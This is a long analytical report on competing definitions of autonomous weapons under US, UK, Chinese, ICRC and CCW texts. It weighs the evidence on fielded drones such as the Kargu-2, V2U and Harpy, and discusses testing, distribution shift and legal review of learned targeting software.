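No agreed international definition exists. The draft that negotiators at the CCW were revising in 2025 characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components that can "identify, and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention in the execution of those tasks. The words "integrated combination" would cover targeting software on a separate computer if it is connected to a weapon. The "and/or" is more troublesome because it arguably covers a homing missile that identifies and hits a ship chosen by the crew that fired it, although most people would not call such a missile autonomous.

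According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the UK now works under the phrase "appropriate human oversight", from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. The phrase sets a duty for people but does not define which machines are autonomous, so Britain has not replaced its old definition with one that sets a similarly high bar.

### Four systems compared

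Israel Aerospace Industries builds the Harpy, which, according to Tan, became a working capability in the early 1990s. A crew launches it from a canister towards an area they have chosen. It circles there until its receiver picks up a signal that matches a hostile radar type on a stored list, and then dives at the source.

A pilot who fires an ordinary anti-radar missile has usually detected a particular radar first. A Harpy crew can launch without knowing whether any radar in the area is switched on, in which case nobody has selected an individual target or a specific group of targets. This makes the Harpy autonomous under the US definition, and Tan reaches the same conclusion but qualifies it with "arguably". If the crew instead sent the Harpy to the known position of one radar battery, with no other matching radar within reach, the weapon could count as semi-autonomous.

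The table compares the Harpy in its searching role with three other systems. The Phalanx, the ship's gun described earlier, is in automatic mode. The image-recognition munition searches an area for tanks with a frozen classifier and dives at the first good match. The planning software drafts and ranks courses of action for a commander and is not connected to any weapon. The entries are interpretations of each definition's wording, not official rulings.

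| System | Defense Science Board | UK doctrine of 2017 | China's five characteristics | US Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | CCW draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Automated | Not autonomous | Not met: the crew can stop it, and it does not learn | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harpy | Automated | Not autonomous | Not met: it does not learn | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
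| Image-recognition munition | Automated | Not autonomous | Not met: it does not learn in use | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Planning software | Autonomous | Arguable | Not met: it is not a weapon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Harpy acts without a person, but it neither plans nor learns. It responds to every matching signal in the same way, and its list of radars changes only when people load a new one. The planning software composes courses of action but cannot carry them out. A definition based on acting without a person therefore includes the Harpy and excludes the planning software, while a definition based on composing courses of action does the reverse.

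The Harpy and the image-recognition munition have the same entry under all six definitions, which is more worrying. An inspector can read the Harpy's list of radar signals and predict fairly well what will trigger it, but nobody can predict the munition's targets by reading its classifier's parameters, and it may dive at a tractor under a tarpaulin.

Small changes to the systems would change how they are classified. If the munition's designers add a planner that works out its search route, its navigation becomes autonomous by the Defense Science Board's test, while its targeting stays automated. If an armed force connects the planning software to a battery of missiles and lets the top-ranked plan run without approval, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon system under the US definition, even though the software's algorithm is unchanged.

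### Objections to each kind of definition

Critics of demanding definitions complain that they can exclude every existing weapon. A government that used the British doctrine could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still buy large numbers of Harpies and image-recognition munitions. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence found that the British definition differed from those of most other governments and asked for a change. The government kept its wording at the time. The complaint is fair when applied to the British doctrine and the Chinese papers, because governments used them to state what they would or would not accept. It applies much less to the Defense Science Board, which was advising on how to develop and adopt a technology, not on which weapons to restrict.

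Defenders of a high bar reply that functional definitions cover automatic defences that ships have carried since 1980. A ban on everything the ICRC's definition covers would leave a crew without its last protection against a missile, and states that own such defences would refuse to sign it. But a definition only settles which weapons the rules are about, and the rules can treat some of those weapons differently from others. The US directive exempts some supervised defences from its extra approval by senior officials, and the ICRC proposes to prohibit only some of the weapons it calls autonomous. A low bar still has the drawback that a government can present a new weapon with a trained classifier as more of the same, by arguing that navies have used "autonomous weapons" for decades.

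A test based on learning has a different fault. It misses some simple weapons that are very dangerous. A mine does not learn, and it may kill a farmer twenty years after the war. A Harpy would dive at a matching radar beside a hospital because nothing in its list of signals represents hospitals. Developers could also escape the test by freezing a model before each mission and retraining it afterwards, as most already seem to do. Learning in service is a good reason for stricter testing, but it does not justify a definition that excludes weapons that do not learn.

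The best objection to functional definitions is that they ignore unpredictability. The table shows this with the Harpy and the image-recognition munition, but the definitions also ignore how long and how widely a weapon searches. A Harpy that searches for ten minutes around a known air-defence site poses much less risk than one that searches a whole province for hours, yet both count as "autonomous". The usual reply is that other rules deal with these differences, and the US directive does have separate requirements on testing, duration and area. That reply holds only when officials apply those rules. Journalists, contract lawyers and diplomats often use the definition alone, although the directive's glossary states that its terms are for the purpose of the directive.

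### The 2026 dispute over the US definition

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Defense Secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. After that the department has to review the directive every year.

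The memorandum defines several terms related to autonomy but not autonomy itself, and it does not order a new definition of an autonomous weapon. It defines "controllability", for example, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify whether someone must be able to correct an attack that is under way, or whether it is enough to fix the software before the next one. A Harpy that its crew cannot recall would not be controllable under the first reading but could be under the second.

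The order followed a dispute in which the meaning of "autonomous" mattered. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The directive does not define "fully autonomous". The weapons safeguard would cover supervised defences such as the Phalanx if the term meant every autonomous weapon under the directive, but far less if it meant only weapons that nobody can override.

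In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rapid update could put US service members and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the department would do to reduce the danger if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. His letter concentrates on the safeguards, but narrowing the definition of "autonomous weapon system" could have the same effect as weakening them, because they would no longer apply to some weapons.

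In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a broader definition. They say that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or munition, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They point to Delta, the system Ukraine uses to coordinate around 400 types of drone, and expect that such software will soon choose and order strikes without a person. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

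The proposal identifies a real weakness. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a developer could try to use this exclusion for software that in practice decides what to strike. But the current wording may already cover more than CSIS suggests. The directive's meaning of "weapon system" comes from the Pentagon's military dictionary, which has long included the equipment and personnel that a weapon needs to work. Software that sends firing orders to missiles could plausibly count as part of such a system. Adding a sentence to the directive to confirm this would be easy and useful.

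Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify, and Bondar and Mande draw two different boundaries. Their formal definition requires the agent to select and engage targets without a person, so it excludes a program whose proposals an officer must approve. But they also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which would include that program and perhaps also software that decides which unit receives ammunition. Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, could be included or excluded. Bondar and Mande also argue that the current definition leaves the software outside the memorandum's system of assurance. This is overstated, because White House policy in the memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable.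 The software would be exempt only from the directive's more specific requirements for weapons.

Their article also shows how easily the two kinds of definition become mixed. It states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, meaning a machine that receives a goal and works out how to achieve it, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements could be true if the first uses a capability test and the second a functional one, but the article does not explain the change.

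Tan, writing in the online journal Just Security in July, prefers to keep the present definitions and fix two parts of them. One is the concept of a "specific target group". He imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. He asks whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

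The glossary already rules out general classes such as "any armoured vehicle", which answers part of Tan's complaint. The scattered formation is a real gap, though, because the directive does not state how long the tanks still count as a group. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. The tanks could then be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, which may contain other tanks, including friendly ones. A swarm that searches the whole circle is in practice looking for a type of target. A revised directive could require the operator to select again once the group has broken up or has gone unseen for a set time.

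Tan's other proposal concerns what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. He finds it unclear where such agents belong in the directive and asks the Pentagon to assign them to categories. Bondar and Mande have a similar worry about software, but Tan's remedy is more modest and probably better. The words "select and engage" describe the dangerous step well enough whether a munition or a server performs it, and most of the uncertainty comes from the terms around them. Worked examples in the directive would resolve more cases than adding the word "agent", which would need its own definition.

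It is unclear whether the department met its deadline. In mid-August 2026, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023. As of early December, three months after the deadline, there appears to be no public report of a revised text, though the department could have issued one without announcing it. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check the list first. If there is a new version, the passages to compare are the definition of an autonomous weapon system, the limits of a specific target group, and the exclusion of systems that are not weapons.

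### Which definition to use

Engineers should apply the Defense Science Board's test to each function separately. The test distinguishes functions that follow rules from those that compose their own courses of action, and this difference determines what engineers have to inspect. They should also record whether the function uses a trained model and whether it can change after delivery, because the test does not determine either. An entry such as "navigation: autonomous, frozen; target recognition: automated response, trained classifier" is more informative than one label for the whole drone.

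A legal reviewer has to start with the definition that binds the armed force, which for a US weapon is in Directive 3000.09. The ICRC's explanation is a good second check because it draws attention to what the user will not know about the target, time and place. Classifying a weapon determines which procedures apply but does not settle whether it is lawful, since a semi-autonomous missile can be unlawful and an autonomous Harpy may be lawful over a stretch of sea where the only radars belong to enemy warships.

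A functional definition is much better for a treaty because other states can at least ask whether a person selected the target, although the answer may be hard to prove. They have little hope of checking whether a weapon understands intent or whether its parameters are frozen. The definition should be broad, with exceptions for ship defences and similar systems written into the text, where other states can see and contest them. China's requirements that a weapon evolve and be impossible to stop would work especially badly in a treaty, because a developer could evade both by freezing the model and adding a stop button, even if operators had no time to press it.

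In ethics, the right definition depends on the moral question. If the objection is that nobody chose to kill this particular person, a functional definition identifies the relevant weapons, including simple ones such as mines. If the concern is that a machine weighed one life against another, the capability test is more relevant, and it may cover planning software whose recommendations an officer approves in seconds. Whether a machine could deserve blame depends on autonomy in the philosophers' more demanding sense, which none of these official definitions is meant to capture.

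## Establishing what a fielded weapon actually does

Applying any of these definitions requires facts about a particular weapon in a particular attack, and outsiders can rarely get them. Suppose two identical drones dive at the same lorry. A soldier marked the lorry on a screen for the first drone, while the second drone's software matched the lorry to an image. A witness on the ground would see no difference. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* adds that even examining a weapon's insides may not reveal what it can do.

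Most drone strikes still involve several people. In its 2026 paper on the US definition, CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. But a typical mission with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. An earlier CSIS study found that Ukraine's AI-equipped drones typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own, so a claim that software chose the target needs specific evidence.

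### Why the evidence is usually poor

A weapon may be able to do more than its owner allows. The Switchblade is a family of small expendable attack drones made by the US company AeroVironment. The company's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today" (quoted in a post by Bode and Watts (2023) for the ICRC's blog). However, Watts notes that AeroVironment also describes the operator of the smaller Switchblade 300 as having to approve each strike and being able to call it off, for instance if a civilian appears. Both statements can be true, since the first is about what the technology would allow and the second is about how soldiers use the weapon. The automated part may also be narrow. According to Tan, a pilot flew earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 most of the way and gave up control only for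 the final dive, when the software could keep chasing the selected target without a radio link.

A weapon's software can change faster than the public record. A drone that needed an operator's approval in June may not need it in August, even with the same airframe, camera and computer. Retraining may change which objects it recognises, and a new settings file may unlock a mode that was already installed. An assessor therefore has to date every piece of evidence and match it to a version of the software, which outsiders can seldom do.

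Much of the public information comes from the companies that sell these weapons. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 loitering munitions. All 24 appeared to have some automated or autonomous navigation, and at least eight appeared to have target-recognition software. Most makers said that an operator approves each strike. Bode and Watts conclude that the weapons seem to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets alone, although they could not verify the claims behind this. The conclusion is much better supported for the eight with recognition software than for the whole group, because a drone that can fly itself to an area and follow a lorry somebody has marked may still be unable to select the lorry itself.

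Companies also have reason to exaggerate how advanced their weapons are when selling to an army, and to deny autonomy and stress human control after a strike causes a scandal. UNIDIR considers boastful marketing and official denials about equally weak evidence.

Wreckage is better evidence, but mainly of a weapon's hardware. Investigators often find a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition models on board a drone. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies use Jetsons, including the drone makers Helsing and Skydio, and Nvidia describes the Orin version as a consumer product for students, developers and startups. A Jetson in a wreck shows that the drone could have run such a model. The computer may have been choosing targets, but it may equally have been following landmarks or keeping the camera on a vehicle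 that a pilot had marked.

### A procedure for assessing a reported strike

1. List the weapon's functions, separating navigation, search, recognition, tracking, target selection, the decision to strike and the ability to call a strike off. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, provide a model for this.
2. Find out which of these functions software performs, and by which design. Evidence that a drone navigates by itself is not evidence that it selects targets.
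3. Ask who selected the target, and when. A person who chose only the search area did not select the target.
4. Ask what happens if the radio link fails. The weapon may crash, return, continue to a target that an operator has already chosen, or search for a new one. Only searching for a new target requires software to select it, but news reports often call any drone that works under jamming autonomous.
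5. Grade each source separately for each claim it supports. A good source on a drone's hardware may be a poor one on who chose its target.

| Evidence | What an assessor can learn from it | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Sensors, computer, radio and warhead | Which mode was on, and often which software version |
| Video of the strike | The flight path and what the weapon hit | Who or what chose the target |
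| Advertising | Functions the maker wants to sell | Whether they work, and whether the buyer switched them on |
| Official denial | The stated policy | Whether crews followed it |
| Operators' accounts | Who did what, as the crew understood it | What the software did without the crew noticing |
| Mission logs and the matching software | Mode, state of the link and time of target selection | How the weapon would behave elsewhere |

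An admission that harms the speaker's case deserves more weight than a claim that helps it. Repetition doesn't add evidence, so if fifty newspapers report the same paragraph from one official document, the assessor still has one source.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a four-rotor attack drone from the Turkish company STM, weighs 7 kilograms and can fly for 30 minutes. It became famous because of a few lines in a report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The panel was describing a 2020 offensive by forces allied to the Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, against forces led by Khalifa Haftar.

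According to the panel, uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and remotely engaged supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The panel's wording does not establish that this was the first attack by a weapon that chose human targets for itself, although many news reports treated it as such. The "or" means that the panel does not attribute any particular strike to the Kargu-2, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel does not state for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The ability to attack without a data link does not show that a munition chose its own target, because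 it may still have had a link at the time, and a missile also needs no link to chase a lorry that a human picked. The best support for autonomous selection is the word "find", which suggests that the drone looked for targets after launch.

The sourcing is also thin. The panel footnotes several nearby claims but not the sentence about programming. It dates the announcement of the offensive to 27 March 2020 and says it identified the transfer of Kargu-2s on 27 May. The drones may have arrived earlier, but the panel gives no date or place for a Kargu-2 strike. Its list of equipment sent to the same side also includes the Harpy, which does search for targets without a link to an operator. The general sentence about autonomous weapons may have been partly about the Harpy, although the panel does not say so.

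STM replied that operators carry out the drone's missions in full. But Bode and Watts found that before the UN report the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning algorithms. EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, later said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, but TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as adding, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." The admission is more informative than the denial because it did not help his case. An engineer who had worked on the Kargu told CEPA's author privately in October 2023 that the system is not programmed to attack without human supervision. The engineer was well placed to know but is anonymous and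 has an interest in the answer.

There is fairly good evidence that the Kargu-2 can recognise and track objects, because STM has described these functions both when selling the drone and when defending it. It remains unproven whether any Kargu-2 selected its own target in Libya. Ground-station logs and the settings that crews loaded before launch could probably show whether one did, but neither is public. There is no evidence that the drone plans or that it learns in the field, since "deep learning" in a brochure refers to how engineers trained the software.

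STM has since promoted autonomy more openly. At a 2025 arms fair in Istanbul, it showed a film of six Kargus that detect a mock vehicle and a group of personnel and then divide automatically, with three drones diving at each (STM, 2025). A fixed rule that assigns armour-piercing warheads to vehicles and anti-personnel warheads to people would be enough to produce this division. In an STM press release, Güleryüz also called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous". The film and press release are evidence of what the company was offering in 2025, but they do not establish what its drones did five years earlier.

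### Russia's V2U

The evidence about the V2U, a Russian expendable drone with a 3-kilogram warhead, is better because Ukraine has recovered examples. Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the agency described the drone's key feature as its ability to search for and select targets using AI. The drone contained a single GPS module and a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) is more cautious about the drone's abilities and notes that its manufacturer is unclear.

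Calibre Defence analyst Sam Cranny-Evans examined what the listed parts would allow. The camera and computer could guide the drone by comparing the ground with images loaded before the flight, and a downward-facing laser sensor might help. A well-trained model could also recognise tanks and howitzers, which look unlike most other objects in view. But both armies use many civilian vehicles near the front, and these would be very hard to classify unless uniformed soldiers were getting in. Cranny-Evans could not establish what the Russians had trained the software to attack. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes the drone as scanning for matches to pre-loaded images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences, which would mean it recognises targets but does not learn in flight.

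An operator can also fly the V2U by hand over the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card, so a strike by a V2U is not necessarily autonomous. Serhii Flash, a Ukrainian radio specialist, wrote that on 24 May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in the market place. It is unclear from the public account whether the software mistook the cars for military vehicles, the Russians had trained it to attack civilian ones, or a pilot chose the market.

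Flash also reported 30 to 50 V2U flights a day and assumed that the Russians were training the software to recognise targets. If so, the drones would have to return or transmit their recordings, and engineers would retrain the model between flights. This guess about retraining is plausible, but it is not evidence of online learning. The evidence for planning is equally weak. Flash said that coloured markings on the wings let the drones recognise each other, but drones can keep formation without planning by following simple rules about distance. The number of flights also does not show how often the drones found or hit the right target.

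As noted earlier, the 2026 CSIS paper contradicts itself about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy on a drone. It states that Russia "has come closest" with the V2U, yet also calls the drone "fully autonomous". Its standard for end-to-end autonomy includes planning a route, navigating without GPS and choosing how to strike, and no public evidence shows that the V2U does all of this. The V2U may still be an autonomous weapon under the US directive. Russia has probably fielded a drone that can pick targets by their appearance, but nobody outside Russia has shown how often it does so in combat.

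A similar gap exists for the Shahed MS001, a long-range Russian attack drone of Iranian design. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays a Ukrainian official's claim that the drone identifies targets by itself. The Jetson computer reportedly on board makes this technically plausible, but identifying a target is different from deciding to attack it.

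### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each drone also had software that could adjust its flight path after it lost the pilot's radio signal and use its camera to identify and prioritise targets. Tan adds that the drones could "autonomously detonate on impact", but an ordinary contact fuse does this too, so it should not count as evidence of AI.

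On this account, people chose what to attack and the software helped complete the attack. The claim about prioritising is harder to classify. If an operator marked a row of bombers and the software picked one of them, the drone would probably be semi-autonomous under US policy, because a person had still selected the group. If the software could switch to an aircraft outside the row, the drone would be closer to an autonomous weapon. Tan's short summary does not have enough detail to settle this, so an assessor would want to see recordings of the operators' screens.

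The operation is good evidence of recognition and terminal guidance in combat, but there is no sign of learning during the attack and no clear evidence of planning. A drone that adjusts its path may be comparing several routes, or it may just be steering to keep the target in the centre of the picture. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes this simpler kind of machine vision, in which a drone "memorizes" an image of its target and locks on even if the target moves. Storing an image for one flight does not change how the drone will recognise targets on the next.

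The number of damaged aircraft cannot show how well the software worked. An assessor would need to know how many drones lost their link, how many of those went on to hit an aircraft the operator had selected, and how piloted drones performed in similar conditions. Even a high success rate would not show that the software would work on a busy road, because parked bombers are large and still, and very little else on an airfield looks like them.

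### Anduril's Altius

Anduril says that its Lattice software lets the Altius 600 and 700 recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups under "a single human operator". Tan reports that the company has marketed the drone with an operator "on the loop". The limits on its autonomy seem tighter in practice, since the chief executive described the operator as in the loop in the 2023 account mentioned earlier.

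Anduril made both the broad claim about capability and the narrower one about use. The narrower claim is somewhat more credible because it makes the product sound less impressive, but the company also had a reason to reassure the public. That claim is now three years old, and updates may have changed the software since.

It is unclear what enforces the restriction. The software might block every attack until an operator approves it, or approval might be a setting that a unit can turn off, or only an instruction in the manual. The drone would look the same to an observer in each case, but a commander under pressure could decide in seconds to ignore an instruction in the manual. A buyer could test the restriction on a range by cutting the link to the operator while a valid target is in view and checking whether the drone attacks.

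The company claims that the Altius performs recognition and tracking, but there is no public evidence that it learns in use. Coordination within a group might involve planning, for example if Lattice compares several ways of dividing targets among the drones, but the company's general description does not establish this.

### Claims about swarms

The newest claims concern swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other rather than just fly at the same time. In mid-2026, Colonel Pavlenko, a senior Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer, told the defence publisher Janes that Russia mounts a long-range "combination attack" with waves of drones and ballistic missiles at least once a week, and that this differs from a swarm. Some of the drones form a radio network for command and control, but such a network may only relay an operator's orders. Pavlenko said that even when Russia launches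 hundreds of drones simultaneously, they do not arrive together after flying 200 kilometres, which gives the defenders time to react.

A better test for a swarm is whether the other drones change their behavior when one is lost. Swarmer's software may pass this test. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred missions with the software, which lets a group of drones decide which of them strikes first. This is probably the best public evidence of something like planning in combat. However, a fixed rule such as "the nearest drone goes first" would also produce an order of attack, so to demonstrate planning, the developer would have to show that the software compares alternatives. The mission count also does not show how many drones took part, whether people had already selected the targets, or how often the attacks succeeded.

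Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays a much larger claim, that one swarm can include up to 690 drones that redistribute their roles when one fails. The figure describes what the software can supposedly handle, and it deserves a low grade until somebody documents a flight near that size.

Evidence from the 2026 war in Iran points to a different use of AI, which Tan describes as automating or advising on steps before and after crews aim and fire their weapons. This use is a serious matter for the people who supervise such software, but the evidence does not show that any drone or missile in that war selected its own target.

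## Testing a system for situations its designers did not foresee

An armed force can inspect the software and logs of its own weapons, which outsiders seldom see, but it still has to find out what those weapons will do in situations that have never occurred. How much it can learn from tests depends on how the weapon chooses its actions.

Suppose a drone's rules depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the radio link works and whether the fuel has fallen below a third. These conditions can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A computer can quickly test them all and compare each response with the one the designers intended. This covers every case the rules can distinguish, but it cannot show whether the sensors report the conditions correctly or whether the intended responses are wise.

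Testers cannot check a camera-based recogniser on every possible picture. Even for a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits. Most are meaningless speckle, but the meaningful ones are still too many to list. Testers have to choose a sample of situations and infer how the system will behave in the rest, and the inference is reliable only to the extent that the sample resembles real use. This is a large part of why learned software is hard to approve. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that no civil or military pathway existed to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

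### Distribution shift and confident errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used. It can be a change in the weather, the camera angle, the enemy's camouflage or the mix of vehicles on a road. It often reduces accuracy, and the model's scores may not reflect the drop.

A very simple recogniser illustrates the reason. Suppose it judges vehicles by length alone and was trained on civilian cars about 4 metres long and military lorries about 8 metres long. Training produces the score *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−2(*L* − 6))), where *L* is the length in metres and a high *p* means "military". A typical car scores 0.02 and a typical lorry 0.98. A 12-metre civilian bus, a type of vehicle not in the training examples, scores 0.99999.

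The recogniser therefore gives the bus a higher score than any ordinary lorry. The score depends on how far an object lies from the boundary between the two categories, and an unfamiliar object can lie far on the wrong side. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would make things worse, because the recogniser would reject the typical lorry and still report the bus. Real networks use thousands of features, but many of these networks end with a similar formula.

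A better safeguard is a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data. Here the software could leave anything longer than 9 metres unclassified. In 2016 the Defense Science Board similarly recommended designing autonomous systems so that people can tell, during use, whether a system is still within its "envelope of competence". That envelope is easy to define for one feature, but defining it for thousands is a hard research problem, because an image can be ordinary in each feature and still combine them in an unusual way.

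Distribution shift also affects policies learned by trial and error. *BVR Sim* (2026), which presents an open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, reports a test of a policy trained only on a simulated F-16. The policy issues high-level commands, which a separate controller turns into aircraft movements. The researchers froze the policy and had it fight a rule-following opponent 960 times in each of five aircraft. They ran these fights once with controller settings suited to each aircraft and once with the F-16's settings for all five.

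| Simulated aircraft | Wins with suitable controller settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

In the F-22, the policy won four in five fights with suitable controller settings and none with the F-16's settings, although its parameters were the same in both tests. Broader training did not solve the problem, as a second policy trained on all five aircraft won 77.1 per cent of its F-22 fights with suitable settings and 0.3 per cent without them. These figures come from archived totals, so they are weak evidence about which training method is best, but the drop in wins is far too large to be chance. A tester who examined only the policy would have missed the fault, because it lay in the combination of policy and controller.

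*Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, warned that agents would fail in environments slightly different from the one they learned in, and proposed training them in several simulators. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), more of what an agent learns carries over to a real aircraft when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. Real flight data is scarce and often classified, so it is difficult to check how closely a simulation matches reality.

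### What a clean test record is worth

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which testers can find by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small failure rates the bound is roughly 3/*n*. It is 1 per cent after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

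Even after 3,000 trials without a failure, a system could still fail ten times in 10,000 uses. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials match real use. Three hundred flights over one desert range in one dry week provide almost no evidence about performance in snow or under jamming, even if all of them succeed. A million simulator runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.0003 per cent on the failure rate in the simulator, but the rate in real use may be higher.

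The system must also stay the same. After an update, engineers must restart the count of trials unless they can demonstrate that the change could not affect the function they tested. A model retrained every week would need about 430 failure-free trials a day to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1 per cent before the next version replaced it.

### Why an accurate recogniser can be wrong most of the time

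Suppose a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time on both military and civilian vehicles, and is shown 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. It flags 95 of the military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. As with the lorries and tractors earlier, false flags outnumber correct ones, which make up only about 16 per cent of the total.

In a test set with 5,000 vehicles of each kind, 95 per cent of the same recogniser's flags would be right. That share depends on the mix of vehicles, so it can change even when the individual vehicles do not. A change in the mix alone is a distribution shift. Testers should therefore report the two error rates separately and calculate the share of correct flags for the mix a unit expects to meet.

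The developers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, without missing more military vehicles, for 90 per cent of the flags on this road to be right. To demonstrate that rate by the 3/*n* rule, they would have to test the system on about 3,000 civilian vehicles typical of the area and get no false flags.

### When to repeat the legal review

Test results also matter to the lawyers who review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Each state runs its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy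 requires legal reviews of weapons.

The reviewer asks, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. For a rifle, the answers depend on a design that may not change for decades, while for a trained recogniser they depend largely on test results for one version of the software under stated conditions. Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon but contains no criterion for when a change makes an existing weapon new.

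The 2023 text of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. A modified version of one of these weapons must go through that approval again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. Smaller changes after the first operational tests still require further testing, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded and to examine any new operating state.

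The directive lets officials decide what "substantially" means. It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Rapid reprogramming is sensible in a war, but it creates more versions to test. A hundred updates may each look too small to need a new review and still add up to a very different weapon. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one the lawyers examined, rather than with the version just before it. Online learning makes this comparison difficult because there may be no separate versions.

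One reply is to freeze the model after the review, so that the lawyers know exactly what they approved. Freezing is necessary for a reliable review but not enough, because conditions can still change, as they did for the Avengers team in Ukraine.

Developers can also allow updates only within bounds they have already tested. For the reconnaissance drone described earlier, they might let the estimated chance of loss on each route vary between 0.02 and 0.5, and test the drone at both ends. This works when there are only a few quantities and people can interpret them. With 20 such quantities, there are over a million combinations of extremes to test. The individual parameters of a neural network have no meaning that people can read, so developers have to set bounds on the network's behaviour instead.

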